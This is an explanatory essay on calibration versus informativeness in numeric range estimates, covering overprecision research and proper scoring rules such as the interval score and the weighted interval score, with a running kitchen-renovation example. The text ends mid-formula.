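# How an AI assistant should balance informativeness against calibration in numeric estimates

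## What do calibration and informativeness mean for a number?

A numeric estimate is a guess at a quantity the estimator does not know, such as a cost, a date, a distance or next year's inflation rate. Because the guess may be wrong, a careful estimator gives a range and must decide how wide to make it. A wide range will almost surely contain the true value but may be of little help, and narrowing it makes it more useful but more likely to miss. Meteorologists, economists and statisticians have worked on this trade-off for decades, and psychologists have tested how well people handle it. AI assistants face it whenever a user asks for a number that nobody can look up.

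A homeowner in the United States asks an assistant what a kitchen renovation will cost. The assistant could answer "$24,000", "$22,000 to $28,000", or "somewhere between $1,000 and $1 million". The single figure doesn't show how far off it might be. The $6,000 range looks narrow enough to plan with, if it can be trusted. The widest range is nearly certain to be right, but the homeowner already knew the cost would fall within it.

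The *Home Renovation Trends Study* by the home-design company Houzz (2026) reports that the median kitchen renovation in 2025 cost $24,000, the 90th percentile was $100,000, and some renovations cost $400,000 or more. The median and the 90th percentile are quantiles. A quantile is the value below which an unknown quantity falls with a given probability, so for the cost of a kitchen renovation picked at random from the survey, $24,000 is the 50% quantile and $100,000 is the 90% quantile.

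A prediction interval (an everyday "range") has a lower bound, an upper bound, and a probability, called the nominal level, that the unknown value lies between them. Any two quantiles make an interval. For example, $24,000 to $100,000 is a 40% interval because half of the kitchens cost less than $24,000 and a tenth cost more than $100,000. Forecasters usually report central intervals, which leave equal probability on both sides, so a central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The assistant gave no nominal level with any of its three answers, so the homeowner cannot tell whether "$22,000 to $28,000" means "almost certainly" or "more likely than not".

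### One range can miss, but only a set can be miscalibrated

Suppose the assistant does better and gives a 90% interval of $10,000 to $80,000, and the kitchen ends up costing $95,000. We can't tell from one kitchen whether the assistant was wrong to attach 90% to that range, because a well-calibrated 90% range still misses one time in ten. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) made the same point about probabilities for single statements in *Calibration of Probabilities*. A person who gives a statement a 70% chance hasn't shown bad judgment if it turns out to be false, but would have if they gave 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turned out to be true.

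Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many estimates. For intervals, the simplest test is to compare coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, with the nominal level. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who call quantiles "fractiles", describe two standard comparisons: half of the true values should fall between a forecaster's 25% and 75% quantiles, and only 2% should fall outside the 1% and 99% quantiles. Both are useful because their results can differ. In one experiment reviewed in the paper, 56% of the true values fell inside the 50% ranges, which is not far off, but 10% fell outside the 98% ranges, five times too many.

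Ranges that are too narrow for their stated confidence level show overprecision. The term comes from Moore and Healy (2008). *The Trouble With Overconfidence* distinguishes it from two other things people call overconfidence, which are overestimating one's own performance and wrongly believing oneself better than others. The distinction matters for numeric estimates because overprecision doesn't depend on optimism. For example, an assistant that answers "$90,000 to $95,000, with 90% probability" about a kitchen it hasn't seen is overprecise, even though it is pessimistic about the cost.

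A small set of estimates is weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get nine or ten hits in about 15% of sets of ten estimates. Calibration is even harder to check at high confidence levels, because there are few misses to count. In the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals* (2016), his colleague Bob Carpenter recalls not knowing what to do when 4 of 30 cases fell outside their 95% intervals. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have four or more misses in 30 about 6% of the time, so this result is suspicious but not strong evidence of miscalibration.

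### Two forecasters with the same coverage

You can't tell from coverage alone whether the ranges are useful. Suppose ten homeowners each ask two forecasters, Ada and Ben, for a 90% range for what their kitchen will cost. Ada knows roughly what American kitchens cost and gives everyone the same range. Ben first asks about the size of the room, the cabinets and the appliances. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

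| Kitchen | Actual cost | Ada's 90% range | Ben's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5–120 | 12–30 |
| 2 | 24 | 5–120 | 14–34 |
| 3 | 31 | 5–120 | 18–42 |
| 4 | 52 | 5–120 | 38–72 |
| 5 | 44 | 5–120 | 35–65 |
| 6 | 88 | 5–120 | 60–115 |
| 7 | 135 | 5–120 (miss) | 90–160 |
| 8 | 9 | 5–120 | 6–18 |
| 9 | 71 | 5–120 | 40–68 (miss) |
| 10 | 27 | 5–120 | 16–38 |

Each forecaster misses once, so each has 90% coverage. Ada's ranges are $115,000 wide and Ben's average about $31,000. Suppose each homeowner has $50,000 to spend. Ada's range doesn't help any of the ten judge whether that is enough. From Ben's ranges, five can conclude that it very probably is (kitchens 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10) and two that it very probably isn't (6 and 7), while the other three still can't tell.

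Informativeness is how much an estimate rules out, and Ben's estimates rule out far more. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast distribution or interval is, whatever the outcome. The two usually go together when a forecaster is calibrated, but they differ when he is not. For example, "$22,000 to $28,000" is very sharp, but if the assistant had no good reason to exclude $40,000, the homeowner learns nothing true from that exclusion.

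### Maximize sharpness, subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned this kind of comparison into a rule, which is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. A narrower range counts in a forecaster's favour only if the forecasts are calibrated. Without that condition, the rule would favour the bare "$24,000", because a forecast with all its probability on one point is perfectly sharp. Such a forecast is also probably badly calibrated, as *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) points out. A reader can measure sharpness from the ranges alone, but has to wait for the bills to check calibration, which depends on both forecasts and outcomes.

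A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues isolates the difference between Ada and Ben. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster sees μ. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively, so checking coverage doesn't distinguish them. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Not seeing μ makes the intervals wider by a factor of √2, the ratio of the two standard deviations.

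Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of predicting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border, over 5,136 forecasts in 2003. The simplest used the latest reading as its forecast and set the interval from the spread of its recent errors. Its 90% intervals covered 89.2% of outcomes, with an average width of 7.51 metres per second. A standard time-series model covered 90.4% with a width of 6.55. A model that also used readings from nearby weather towers covered 88.4% with a width of 5.31. Anyone who checked only coverage would have seen little difference between the methods, and might even have rated the third one lowest, although it used the most information and gave the narrowest intervals.

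The rule favors the sharper of two calibrated forecasters, and *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes making that choice as the principle's purpose. But matching coverage is a weaker test of calibration than it looks. Suppose five kitchens have costs that are hard to predict, with honest 90% ranges $100,000 wide, and five easy ones have honest ranges $10,000 wide. The average width is $55,000. A forecaster who trims the hard ranges to $78,000 and doubles the easy ones to $20,000 brings the average down to $49,000. If errors follow a normal curve, his coverage falls to 80% on the hard kitchens and rises to 99.9% on the easy ones, which still averages 90%. He looks calibrated and sharper than an honest forecaster, but the owners of the hard kitchens have "90%" ranges that miss one time in five.

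Gneiting and colleagues built mathematical examples of this sort and conjectured that a strong enough form of calibration would exclude them. According to Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Tsyplakov later proved that the condition needed is autocalibration. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, across all the occasions when he issues a particular forecast, the outcomes are distributed as that forecast states, which is not true of the forecaster who trimmed the hard ranges.

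Perfect autocalibration is hard to achieve, however. Pohle objects that the principle of "sharpness subject to calibration" applies only to forecasters who have it, and that everyone else may have to give up some calibration to gain information, or the reverse. The wind forecasts are a mild case, in which a 19% narrower range came with a two-point loss of coverage. The principle provides no way to decide whether that trade is worthwhile. A proper scoring rule does, by giving forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. The model with the tower readings came first by such a score.

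Most people's ranges are too narrow, so a forecaster who doubts his own calibration should widen his. But he may have already allowed for this when he chose them, and widening them twice would make them too wide. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), Gelman suggests writing down the uncorrected range first and then applying a fixed correction. He supposes that a casual "50%" range contains the truth about a third of the time. On a normal curve, going from 33% to 50% coverage means multiplying the width by about 1.5. For quantities that can't be negative, he does this on a logarithmic scale, which divides the lower bound and multiplies the upper bound by the same factor. He tried it on the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage. His first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, which the correction widened to between 13,000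 and 150,000. The answer was 89,214, inside his first range. One case can't show whether the correction works, and the method depends on an accurate guess about how narrow the first range was. An assistant with a record of past ranges and outcomes could measure this instead of guessing.

### The belief and the summary of it

The principle also does not specify which nominal level to report. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster's 50% intervals were 1.35 units wide and its 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide. Both came from the same distribution, so neither was a bolder or more cautious forecast than the other, and interval widths are comparable only at the same nominal level.

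Two choices are in play here, and people often run them together. One is how uncertain to be, which is a matter of evidence. The other is which summary of that uncertainty to state, which is a matter of what the number is for. Pohle's notation keeps them apart: a forecaster holds a probability distribution F for the unknown and reports T(F), where T may pick out the mean, one quantile, a pair of quantiles or the whole of F. (Under deep uncertainty, where no single F is well supported, the first step already fails.)

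The kitchen shows both choices at work. A second survey by Houzz (2026), its *Kitchen Trends Study*, splits costs by the scope of the job and the size of the room. A minor remodel of a kitchen under 250 square feet had a median cost of $20,000 and a 90th percentile of $44,000. For a major remodel of a larger kitchen, one that replaces at least all the cabinets and appliances, the figures were $75,000 and $150,000. Fitting a lognormal curve (a normal curve on a logarithmic scale) to each pair of figures gives rough intervals, good enough for illustration:

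| What the assistant knows | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a kitchen | $11,000–$51,000 | $4,000–$150,000 |
| Minor remodel, smaller kitchen | $13,000–$30,000 | $7,000–$55,000 |
| Major remodel, larger kitchen | $52,000–$108,000 | $31,000–$183,000 |

The assistant's knowledge, and therefore what it should believe, changes from one row to the next but not within a row. Knowing more does not always narrow the range in dollars. The 90% interval for the big job is slightly wider in dollars than the one for an unspecified kitchen, but its top is about six times its bottom, compared with almost forty times for the unspecified kitchen.

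Suppose the homeowner sees "$4,000 to $150,000" and asks for a narrower range. The assistant can ask what the job involves and move to another row. Or it can keep its belief and give $11,000 to $51,000, labelled as a 50% interval. Both are honest, but calling $11,000 to $51,000 a 90% range would not be, because the costs of nearly half of such kitchens would fall outside it.

Readers also have to understand the interval's label. Gelman prefers 50% intervals partly because they are easy to check (half should contain the truth) and partly because they show where a value is likely to be instead of attempting an unrealistic near-certainty. But he concedes in the same post that people tend to read a 50% interval as a 95% one out of habit. A homeowner who makes that mistake with a 50% interval of $11,000 to $51,000 will treat $51,000 as the worst case, when about one kitchen in four costs more.

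## Why do people give, and prefer, ranges that are too narrow?

When people are asked for a 95% interval, they give something closer to a 50% one, and some readers mistake a 50% interval for a 95% one. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts the classic case, which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported in 1969. Students gave 98% intervals for several unknown quantities, and 42% of the intervals missed the true value instead of 2%. Warning the students hardly helped. Russo and Schoemaker later asked business managers for 90% intervals about their own industries, and across samples only 38% to 58% of the intervals contained the true value.

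People may give ranges that are too narrow because they are too sure of what they know. They may also know how unsure they are but report a narrower range anyway because they think it makes a better answer. Researchers have found signs of both, and listeners' preferences help explain the second.

### People often prefer a near miss to a wide hit

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. In one, which their 1997 paper describes, the experimenters gave respondents two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them the right answer, 159. Ninety percent preferred 140–150, although only 50–300 contains 159.

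Yaniv and Foster's model has two penalties. One is the error divided by the width, |t − m|/g, where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The same error therefore counts for more when the speaker claimed more precision. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) gives the example of two men who both turn up at 5:15. The one who promised to come at "5:00 pm" seems later than the one who said "fivish".

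The other cost is a penalty for width. People's judgments of how informative a range is roughly follow the logarithm of its width, according to Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*. Adding the two gives

cost = |t − m|/g + α ln g

where α is the weight the listener puts on informativeness, and the estimate with the lower cost wins. Widening a range lowers the first term and raises the second.

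For the UN question, where the true answer is 159, the range 140–150 has a midpoint of 145 and a width of 10, so its penalty is 14/10 + α ln 10, or 1.40 + 2.30α. The range 50–300 has a midpoint of 175 and a width of 250, so its penalty is 16/250 + α ln 250, or 0.06 + 5.52α. With α = 1, the penalties are 3.70 and 5.59. The narrow range has the lower penalty for any α above 0.42. A range gets no credit for containing the true answer, which affects the penalty only through its distance from the midpoint. That distance is about the same for both ranges.

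*Overconfidence as Truth Approximation* (Cevolani and Coraci, 2025) lists three more pairs of ranges from the 1995 studies. In every pair, only the wider range contains the true value.

| True value | Narrower range | Wider range | Narrower range wins if α is above | Respondents preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 (UN members) | 140–150 | 50–300 | 0.42 | narrower |
| 22.5 (US federal education spending, $ billion) | 18–20 | 20–40 | 0.60 | narrower |
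| 1894 | 1870–1890 | 1875–1925 | 0.63 | wider |
| 713 | 800–850 | 600–800 | 1.57 | wider |

People preferred a narrow range that missed the true value when the correct range was 10 or 25 times as wide, but not when it was 2.5 or 4 times as wide. So they care about the truth, up to a point. An α between 0.60 and 0.63 reproduces all four preferences, but not their strength. At that weight the education pair is close to a tie, yet about 80% of respondents chose $18–20 billion.

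None of these ranges came with a stated probability. The experiments therefore show that people prefer narrow ranges, but not that they would accept "90%" ranges that contain the true value less often than that.

### Asking for 95% doesn't widen the range

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster studied speakers instead of listeners. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. For each question, the first group had up to six scales, from a single interval covering the whole range down to very fine units. They marked one interval on one scale, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second group gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

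The ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The 55% drops to 46% without answers on the coarsest scale, which were certain to contain the truth. The people who were supposed to be 95% sure did no better than those who imagined chatting to a friend, and their ranges were not noticeably wider. Each person's median width, over questions in different units, averaged 11.4, 13.2 and 12.9 in the three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant.

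Nobody in the second group was calibrated. Yaniv and Foster calculated how many times wider each person's ranges would have to be to reach 95% coverage. The lowest factor was 5 and the median was 17. If someone estimated the US population at 200 to 260 million, a range five times as wide would be 80 to 380 million, and a range seventeen times as wide would run from below zero to 740 million. Students who hear about these factors in class often say that such ranges would be worthless.

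The factor of 17 overstates how narrow the typical range was. If errors followed a normal curve, widening the ranges by a factor of about 3.5 would raise coverage from 43% to 95%. But 95% coverage of 42 questions allows only two misses, so each person's third-worst answer determines the factor, and some answers were wildly wrong. In the second group, 5.5% of the errors were more than ten times the width of the range. A fixed correction like Gelman's is therefore safer for 50% ranges than for 95% ranges, where a few huge errors determine the result.

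Even so, people who gave a wider range on one question than on another usually made a larger error on it too (the correlations averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on logarithmic scales). In the first group, the hit rate stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest. Those respondents would have been right 5% of the time if they had answered every question on the finest scale, and 67% of the time if they had used the second coarsest. So people widen their ranges when they know less, but only until the range has about an even chance of containing the answer. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a sign of how large an error to expect.

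Their explanation for the narrowness is social. In conversation, people expect an estimate to be reasonably informative, and "zero to one billion" is not. Informativeness is also rewarded sooner than accuracy, because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but can judge its accuracy only once the truth is known. The homeowner who hears "$22,000 to $28,000" is grateful right away and learns about the error only when the bills arrive. People who rate an assistant's answers for training before anyone knows the outcome are in the same position. Delay can't be the whole explanation, since the people who preferred 140–150 already knew that the answer was 159.

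### A range as a guess

In *Good Guesses* (2021), the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern built a general theory of guessing on the same trade-off. Suppose Latif has offers from four law schools, and 38% of people with the same choice have gone to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. Where will he go? "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although it is much more likely to be true than "Yale".

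In their theory, a false guess is worth nothing, and a true guess is worth more the more alternatives it rules out. The expected value of a guess is P × J^Q, where P is the probability that it is true, Q is the share of possible answers it rules out, and J, which is at least 1, is how much the guesser values being informative. When J = 1, only truth matters, and the best guess includes all four schools. When J = 5, the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", which scores 0.68 × 5^0.5 = 1.52, against 1.27 for "Yale". Above a J of about 10, "Yale" is the best guess. "Not Yale" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" also rules out one school and is more likely to be true.

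In a later post, *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Dorst and Mandelkern apply this to ranges. They divide the possible populations of the United Kingdom into ten bands of 10 million each, so "60–80 million" rules out eight bands and "50–100 million" rules out five. By the formula, someone who gives the first range a 60% chance of being right and the second a 95% chance will prefer the first once J passes about 4.6. This person isn't overconfident, because they know that 60–80 million might well be wrong and offer it because it is more informative. When Dorst and Mandelkern simulated guessers with perfectly calibrated beliefs, the guessers' ranges became overprecise at a J of 3 or 4.

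The theory can explain some findings that overconfidence alone does not. For example, people give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the experimenter requests. In one experiment the post cites, the widths of 99% and 75% intervals were statistically indistinguishable. If both intervals reflected what people believe, people would have to put almost a quarter of the probability in a very small part of the range, at its edges. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that everyday questions about uncertain things, such as "What should we expect?", are nearly always requests for a guess, so people treat "give me a 90% interval" as another such request and largely ignore the unfamiliar number.

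People also seem to know that their ranges are too narrow. In another experiment, participants gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the truth. The average estimate was six. This estimate involves no trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because "nine out of ten" is no less informative than "six out of ten".

The theory also explains why the form of the question matters. An experimenter can ask for an 80% interval directly, or ask separately for a number that the person is 90% sure is below the true value and another that they are 90% sure is above it. The two methods should give about the same range, but in one comparison the direct intervals contained the true value 39% of the time and the ranges made from separate bounds 57%. The wish to be informative narrows a direct interval, because "60–80 million" rules out more than "50–100 million". It doesn't pull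 a separate lower bound inwards, because "60 million" rules out no more than "50 million". Anyone who wants an honest range from another person can simply ask for one bound at a time.

The direct intervals fell 41 points short of 80%, and the separate bounds fell 23 points short. If asking for the bounds separately removes all the pressure to be informative, more than half of the original shortfall has another cause, and overconfidence is the obvious candidate.

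The theory doesn't explain the UN result either. If a false guess is worth nothing, someone who knows that the answer is 159 should reject 140–150, but most of the listeners chose it. Dorst and Mandelkern point out that their measure, unlike Yaniv and Foster's, never rewards a range that the speaker knows to be wrong. That is a good property in a rule for speakers, but it doesn't explain the listeners' choice. Cevolani and Coraci explain that choice better by scoring a range on the average distance of its points from the truth, which is 14 for 140–150 and about 64 for 50–300. But in their simulation with an unknown number from 1 to 100, the best answer was a single number, so their account wrongly predicts that people who don't know the truth will give point estimates rather than ranges.

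### Shouldn't someone who understands "90%" comply?

One reader of the post objected that people should widen their ranges when someone specifically asks for 90%, even though nobody has to use 90% ranges in daily life. Another would call a narrow range irrational if the person giving it was competent, understood what a 90% interval is, and earned more money for being calibrated. The usefulness of guesses in conversation would not justify the narrow range in that case.

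Dorst replied that, as far as he knew, most studies had not offered that kind of payment, and that it is hard to design. Paying people whenever their range contains the answer encourages enormous ranges. A bonus for narrow ranges is hard to set, since too large a bonus makes people give narrower ranges than they otherwise would. Paying people to get exactly nine out of ten right is easy to exploit, because they can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one absurd range, such as a UK population of 1 to 2 million.

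He added that even if people stayed overprecise under a sound payment scheme, the mistake would be understandable. In the Stroop task, people asked to name the colour in which a word appears tend to read the word instead. This error comes from a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Breaking the habit of guessing may not be worth the effort for the small sums that experimenters pay.

The first reply is a good reason to distrust the existing experiments, but it doesn't show that people would give calibrated ranges if paid properly. The interval score solves the design problem by setting the penalty for a miss according to the stated confidence level. Dorst accepted that there should be some sensible way to pay people for true 90% intervals, and that his theory predicts wider ranges under it. He wrote that ignoring such a payment would be a failure of at least "local rationality".

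An assistant has less excuse for giving too narrow a range than a student in a laboratory experiment does. A user who asks for a 90% range has already said how much certainty they want, and an assistant that narrows the range to be helpful overrides that choice.

### When no answer is both confident and informative

People can adjust the width of their answers when the rewards change. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied "grain size", or how precise or coarse an answer from memory is. In their first experiment, 40 students answered 40 questions at two fixed widths, such as a 3-year and a 10-year interval for when the tennis player Boris Becker last won Wimbledon. They then chose which of the two answers they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

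The students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time, and 59% of their chosen answers were right, compared with 32% if they had always given the narrow one and 75% if they had always given the wide one. They chose sensibly, since the narrow answers they gave were right half the time, while those they passed over would have been right only 21% of the time. Ackerman and Goldsmith describe a later experiment with money at stake, in which a higher payoff for informativeness led students to accept lower confidence and give more narrow answers. That fits Dorst's expectation that a sound incentive would make a difference.

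Goldsmith and colleagues tested two descriptions of how people choose. The first says that people weigh the probability of each answer against its informativeness and pick the best combination, much as in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula. The second says that people give the narrowest answer that reaches some minimum level of confidence. The minimum-confidence rule matched about 90% of the choices, and the weighing rule matched 76%. This result is consistent with Dorst and Mandelkern's theory, which describes what a good guess achieves without specifying how the mind arrives at it.

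How well a minimum-confidence rule works depends on how accurate people's confidence is. In the second experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues also had students rate the chance that each answer was right. Their ratings averaged 45% for the narrow answers, of which 28% were right, and 71% for the wide answers, of which 65% were right. When a student was equally confident in a narrow and a wide answer, the wide one was about 26 points more likely to be right. So people who widen a range until they feel sure enough will usually stop too early without realizing it.

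The rule also implies that someone who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out would have to say something like "between 1880 and 1970". Ackerman and Goldsmith doubted that people do this, and proposed that answers must also meet a minimum level of informativeness, which depends on the question. Their Israeli judges accepted a 30-year range for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president, but found the same width ridiculous for the year David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated.

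If a person knows enough, some range will satisfy both minimums. To see what happens when no range does, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students 20 moderately hard questions and 20 very hard ones. The students could make their ranges as wide as they liked, and were to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Their confidence averaged 71% on the moderately hard questions and 60% on the very hard ones, and they were right 63% and 37% of the time. If only confidence mattered, they would have widened their ranges on the very hard questions until they felt as sure as on the others. The researchers estimated that the students normally required about 70% confidence before answering. On the very hard questions, 45% of answers fell below the student's own standard, compared with 27% on the others.

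The answers to the very hard questions show both causes of narrow ranges. The students knowingly gave ranges they were unsure of, and they still overestimated the accuracy of those ranges by 23 points.

Another 24 students answered the same questions with the option of saying "don't know". Students following a pure confidence rule would never need this option, because they could always give a wide enough range. They used it on 38% of the questions, and more often on the very hard ones. This removed many of the answers they felt unsure about, and the share of questions on which they gave an answer below their own standard fell from 35% to 17%. But their remaining answers to the very hard questions were right only 39% of the time, hardly more often than in the group without the option, while their average confidence in them was 69%.

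## Which score makes an honest range the best answer?

Dorst thought it should be possible to pay people for true 90% ranges. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier first looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit in 1950. John McCarthy first stated the property clearly in 1956.

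Suppose a forecaster believes that an unknown number follows the distribution Q but reports the distribution P. When the true value y is revealed, they receive a penalty S(P, y). Given their belief Q, the penalty they expect is S(P, Q). The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper score, reporting Q minimizes the penalty a forecaster expects even if Q is wrong, although an expert will usually get a lower penalty than an ignorant forecaster.

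An assistant usually reports a range instead of a whole distribution. The expected penalty should then be lowest for the range the user asked for, calculated from the assistant's own belief. If some score makes that range the only best answer, the range is called "elicitable".

### A price for width and a price for missing

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, does this for central ranges. For a range from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and a true value y, it is

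score = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u.

The forecaster's penalty always includes the width of the range. If the range misses, the penalty also includes 2/α times the distance from the range to the true value. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each dollar of a miss adds $20 to the penalty, compared with $4 at the 50% level.

Ada and Ben gave 90% ranges for the same ten kitchens and each missed once, so they have the same coverage but different average scores. Ada's ranges were all $115,000 wide. Her $15,000 miss adds $300,000 to her score for that kitchen and $30,000 to her average, which comes to $145,000. Ben's ranges averaged $31,300 wide, and his $3,000 miss adds $6,000 to his average, which comes to $37,300.

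To see why honest bounds are best, let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the true value being x or less. Raising the upper bound by a dollar adds a dollar of width for certain. It also saves 2/α dollars if the true value lies above u, which has probability 1 − F(u). The expected score therefore changes at the rate

1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)),

which is zero when F(u) = 1 − α/2. For the lower bound the rate is −1 + (2/α)F(l), which is zero when F(l) = α/2. The second derivatives are (2/α) times the probability density at each bound, which can't be negative, so this is a minimum. The best bounds are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. For a 90% range, it pays to raise the upper bound as long as there is more than a 5% chance of exceeding it.

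Each condition involves only one bound, so a forecaster can work out the lower and upper bounds separately. In the experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people came closer to 80% coverage when they did this.

### What lying costs

Suppose a forecaster's belief about a cost follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The table gives the expected interval score at the 90% level for the honest range and two dishonest ones. The last row is for an expert who knows more about each case and so has a standard deviation of only 5.

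| Range reported | Width | Coverage | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 32.9 | 90% | 8.4 | 41.3 |
| Half as wide | 16.4 | 59% | 46.2 | 62.7 |
| Twice as wide | 65.8 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 65.8 |
| Expert's honest range | 16.4 | 90% | 4.2 | 20.6 |

Halving the range reduces width by 16.4 but adds 37.8 in expected penalties. Doubling it adds 32.9 in width and removes nearly all the penalties, which were only 8.4. False precision and padding therefore worsen the score by about the same amount here.

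The expert's range is exactly as wide as the halved one, but its expected score is a third as large because the forecaster who halves the range lacks the expert's knowledge. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to split the expected score into uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only the overall distribution of costs, which is 41.3 if that distribution is the normal curve above. The expert's knowledge subtracts 20.6 from this, and the other forecaster's miscalibration adds 21.4. The score therefore determines how much discrimination offsets a given amount of miscalibration, which "maximize sharpness, subject to calibration" doesn't do.

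Small errors in a range's width raise the expected score only slightly (lower is better). A range 25% too narrow has an expected score of 45.6, and one 25% too wide 44.0, so it takes many questions to tell a slightly miscalibrated forecaster from an honest one. The overprecision that psychologists usually find raises the score much more. If errors follow a normal curve, someone whose 95% ranges contain the truth 43% of the time, like Yaniv and Foster's respondents, gets more than three times the score of an honest forecaster.

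The interval score also penalizes the forecaster who kept 90% coverage by narrowing his ranges for hard kitchens and widening those for easy ones. His expected score is about $77,700, compared with $69,000 for honest ranges.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same thing in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts, in which some outcomes were much more predictable than others. They compared the honest 95% range with a rule designed to minimize average width while keeping 95% coverage. Both covered 95% of outcomes, but the second rule's average width was 3.79, compared with 4.00 for the honest range. It achieved this by shrinking the range to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Converted to the formula above, its average interval score was 5.2, worse than the honest range's 4.8.

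### The same score, one bound at a time

The pinball loss scores a single quantile. If a forecaster reports q as the τ quantile, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

For a 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each dollar by which the true cost exceeds q and 0.05 for each dollar by which it falls below q. The expected loss is lowest when the true cost has a 5% chance of exceeding q. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

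The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. Ben's range for the ninth kitchen was $40,000 to $68,000, and the kitchen cost $71,000. His lower bound was $31,000 below the cost, for a loss of $1,550 at 5 cents per dollar. His upper bound was $3,000 below it, for a loss of $2,850 at 95 cents per dollar. The losses total $4,400, and multiplying by 2/α, which is 20 here, gives $88,000. The interval formula gives the same result, with $28,000 of width plus a $60,000 penalty. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025), a guide to a forecast-scoring package, gives the same relation with the pinball loss doubled.

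*Evaluating quantile assessments* (2009) shows that scores made for probabilities give the wrong incentives when people apply them to quantiles. Gneiting and Raftery prove that an honest quantile is a best answer under the pinball loss, even if the distance between y and q is replaced with the distance between s(y) and s(q), for any function s that never decreases.

Winkler's version is a natural choice from this family. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that it is essentially the only one that both stays the same when the range and the true value shift by the same amount and treats misses above and below alike.

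### From one range to a whole belief

A single 90% range doesn't reveal where inside it the forecaster expects the value to be. Asking for more quantiles does. The weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, combines the median m with K central ranges:

WIS = [½|y − m| + the sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of range k)] / (K + ½).

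The weights cancel the 2/α in each interval score, so every quantile counts equally, and the weighted score is twice the average pinball loss over all the quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asks for a median and 11 ranges, or 23 quantiles.

Suppose the assistant that knows only that the job is a kitchen gives a median of $24,000, a 50% range of $11,000 to $51,000 and a 90% range of $4,000 to $150,000. The kitchen costs $60,000. The absolute error of the median is $36,000. The 50% range scores $76,000, because it is $40,000 wide and misses by $9,000 at $4 per dollar. The 90% range contains the cost and scores its width, $146,000. In thousands of dollars, the WIS is

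(0.5 × 36 + 0.25 × 76 + 0.05 × 146) / 2.5 = 17.7.

If the assistant had answered just "$24,000", the score would have been the absolute error, $36,000. The ranges halve the penalty in this case. But if the kitchen had cost exactly $24,000, the single number would have scored zero and the ranges would have scored $6,900.

With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F, this is

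CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

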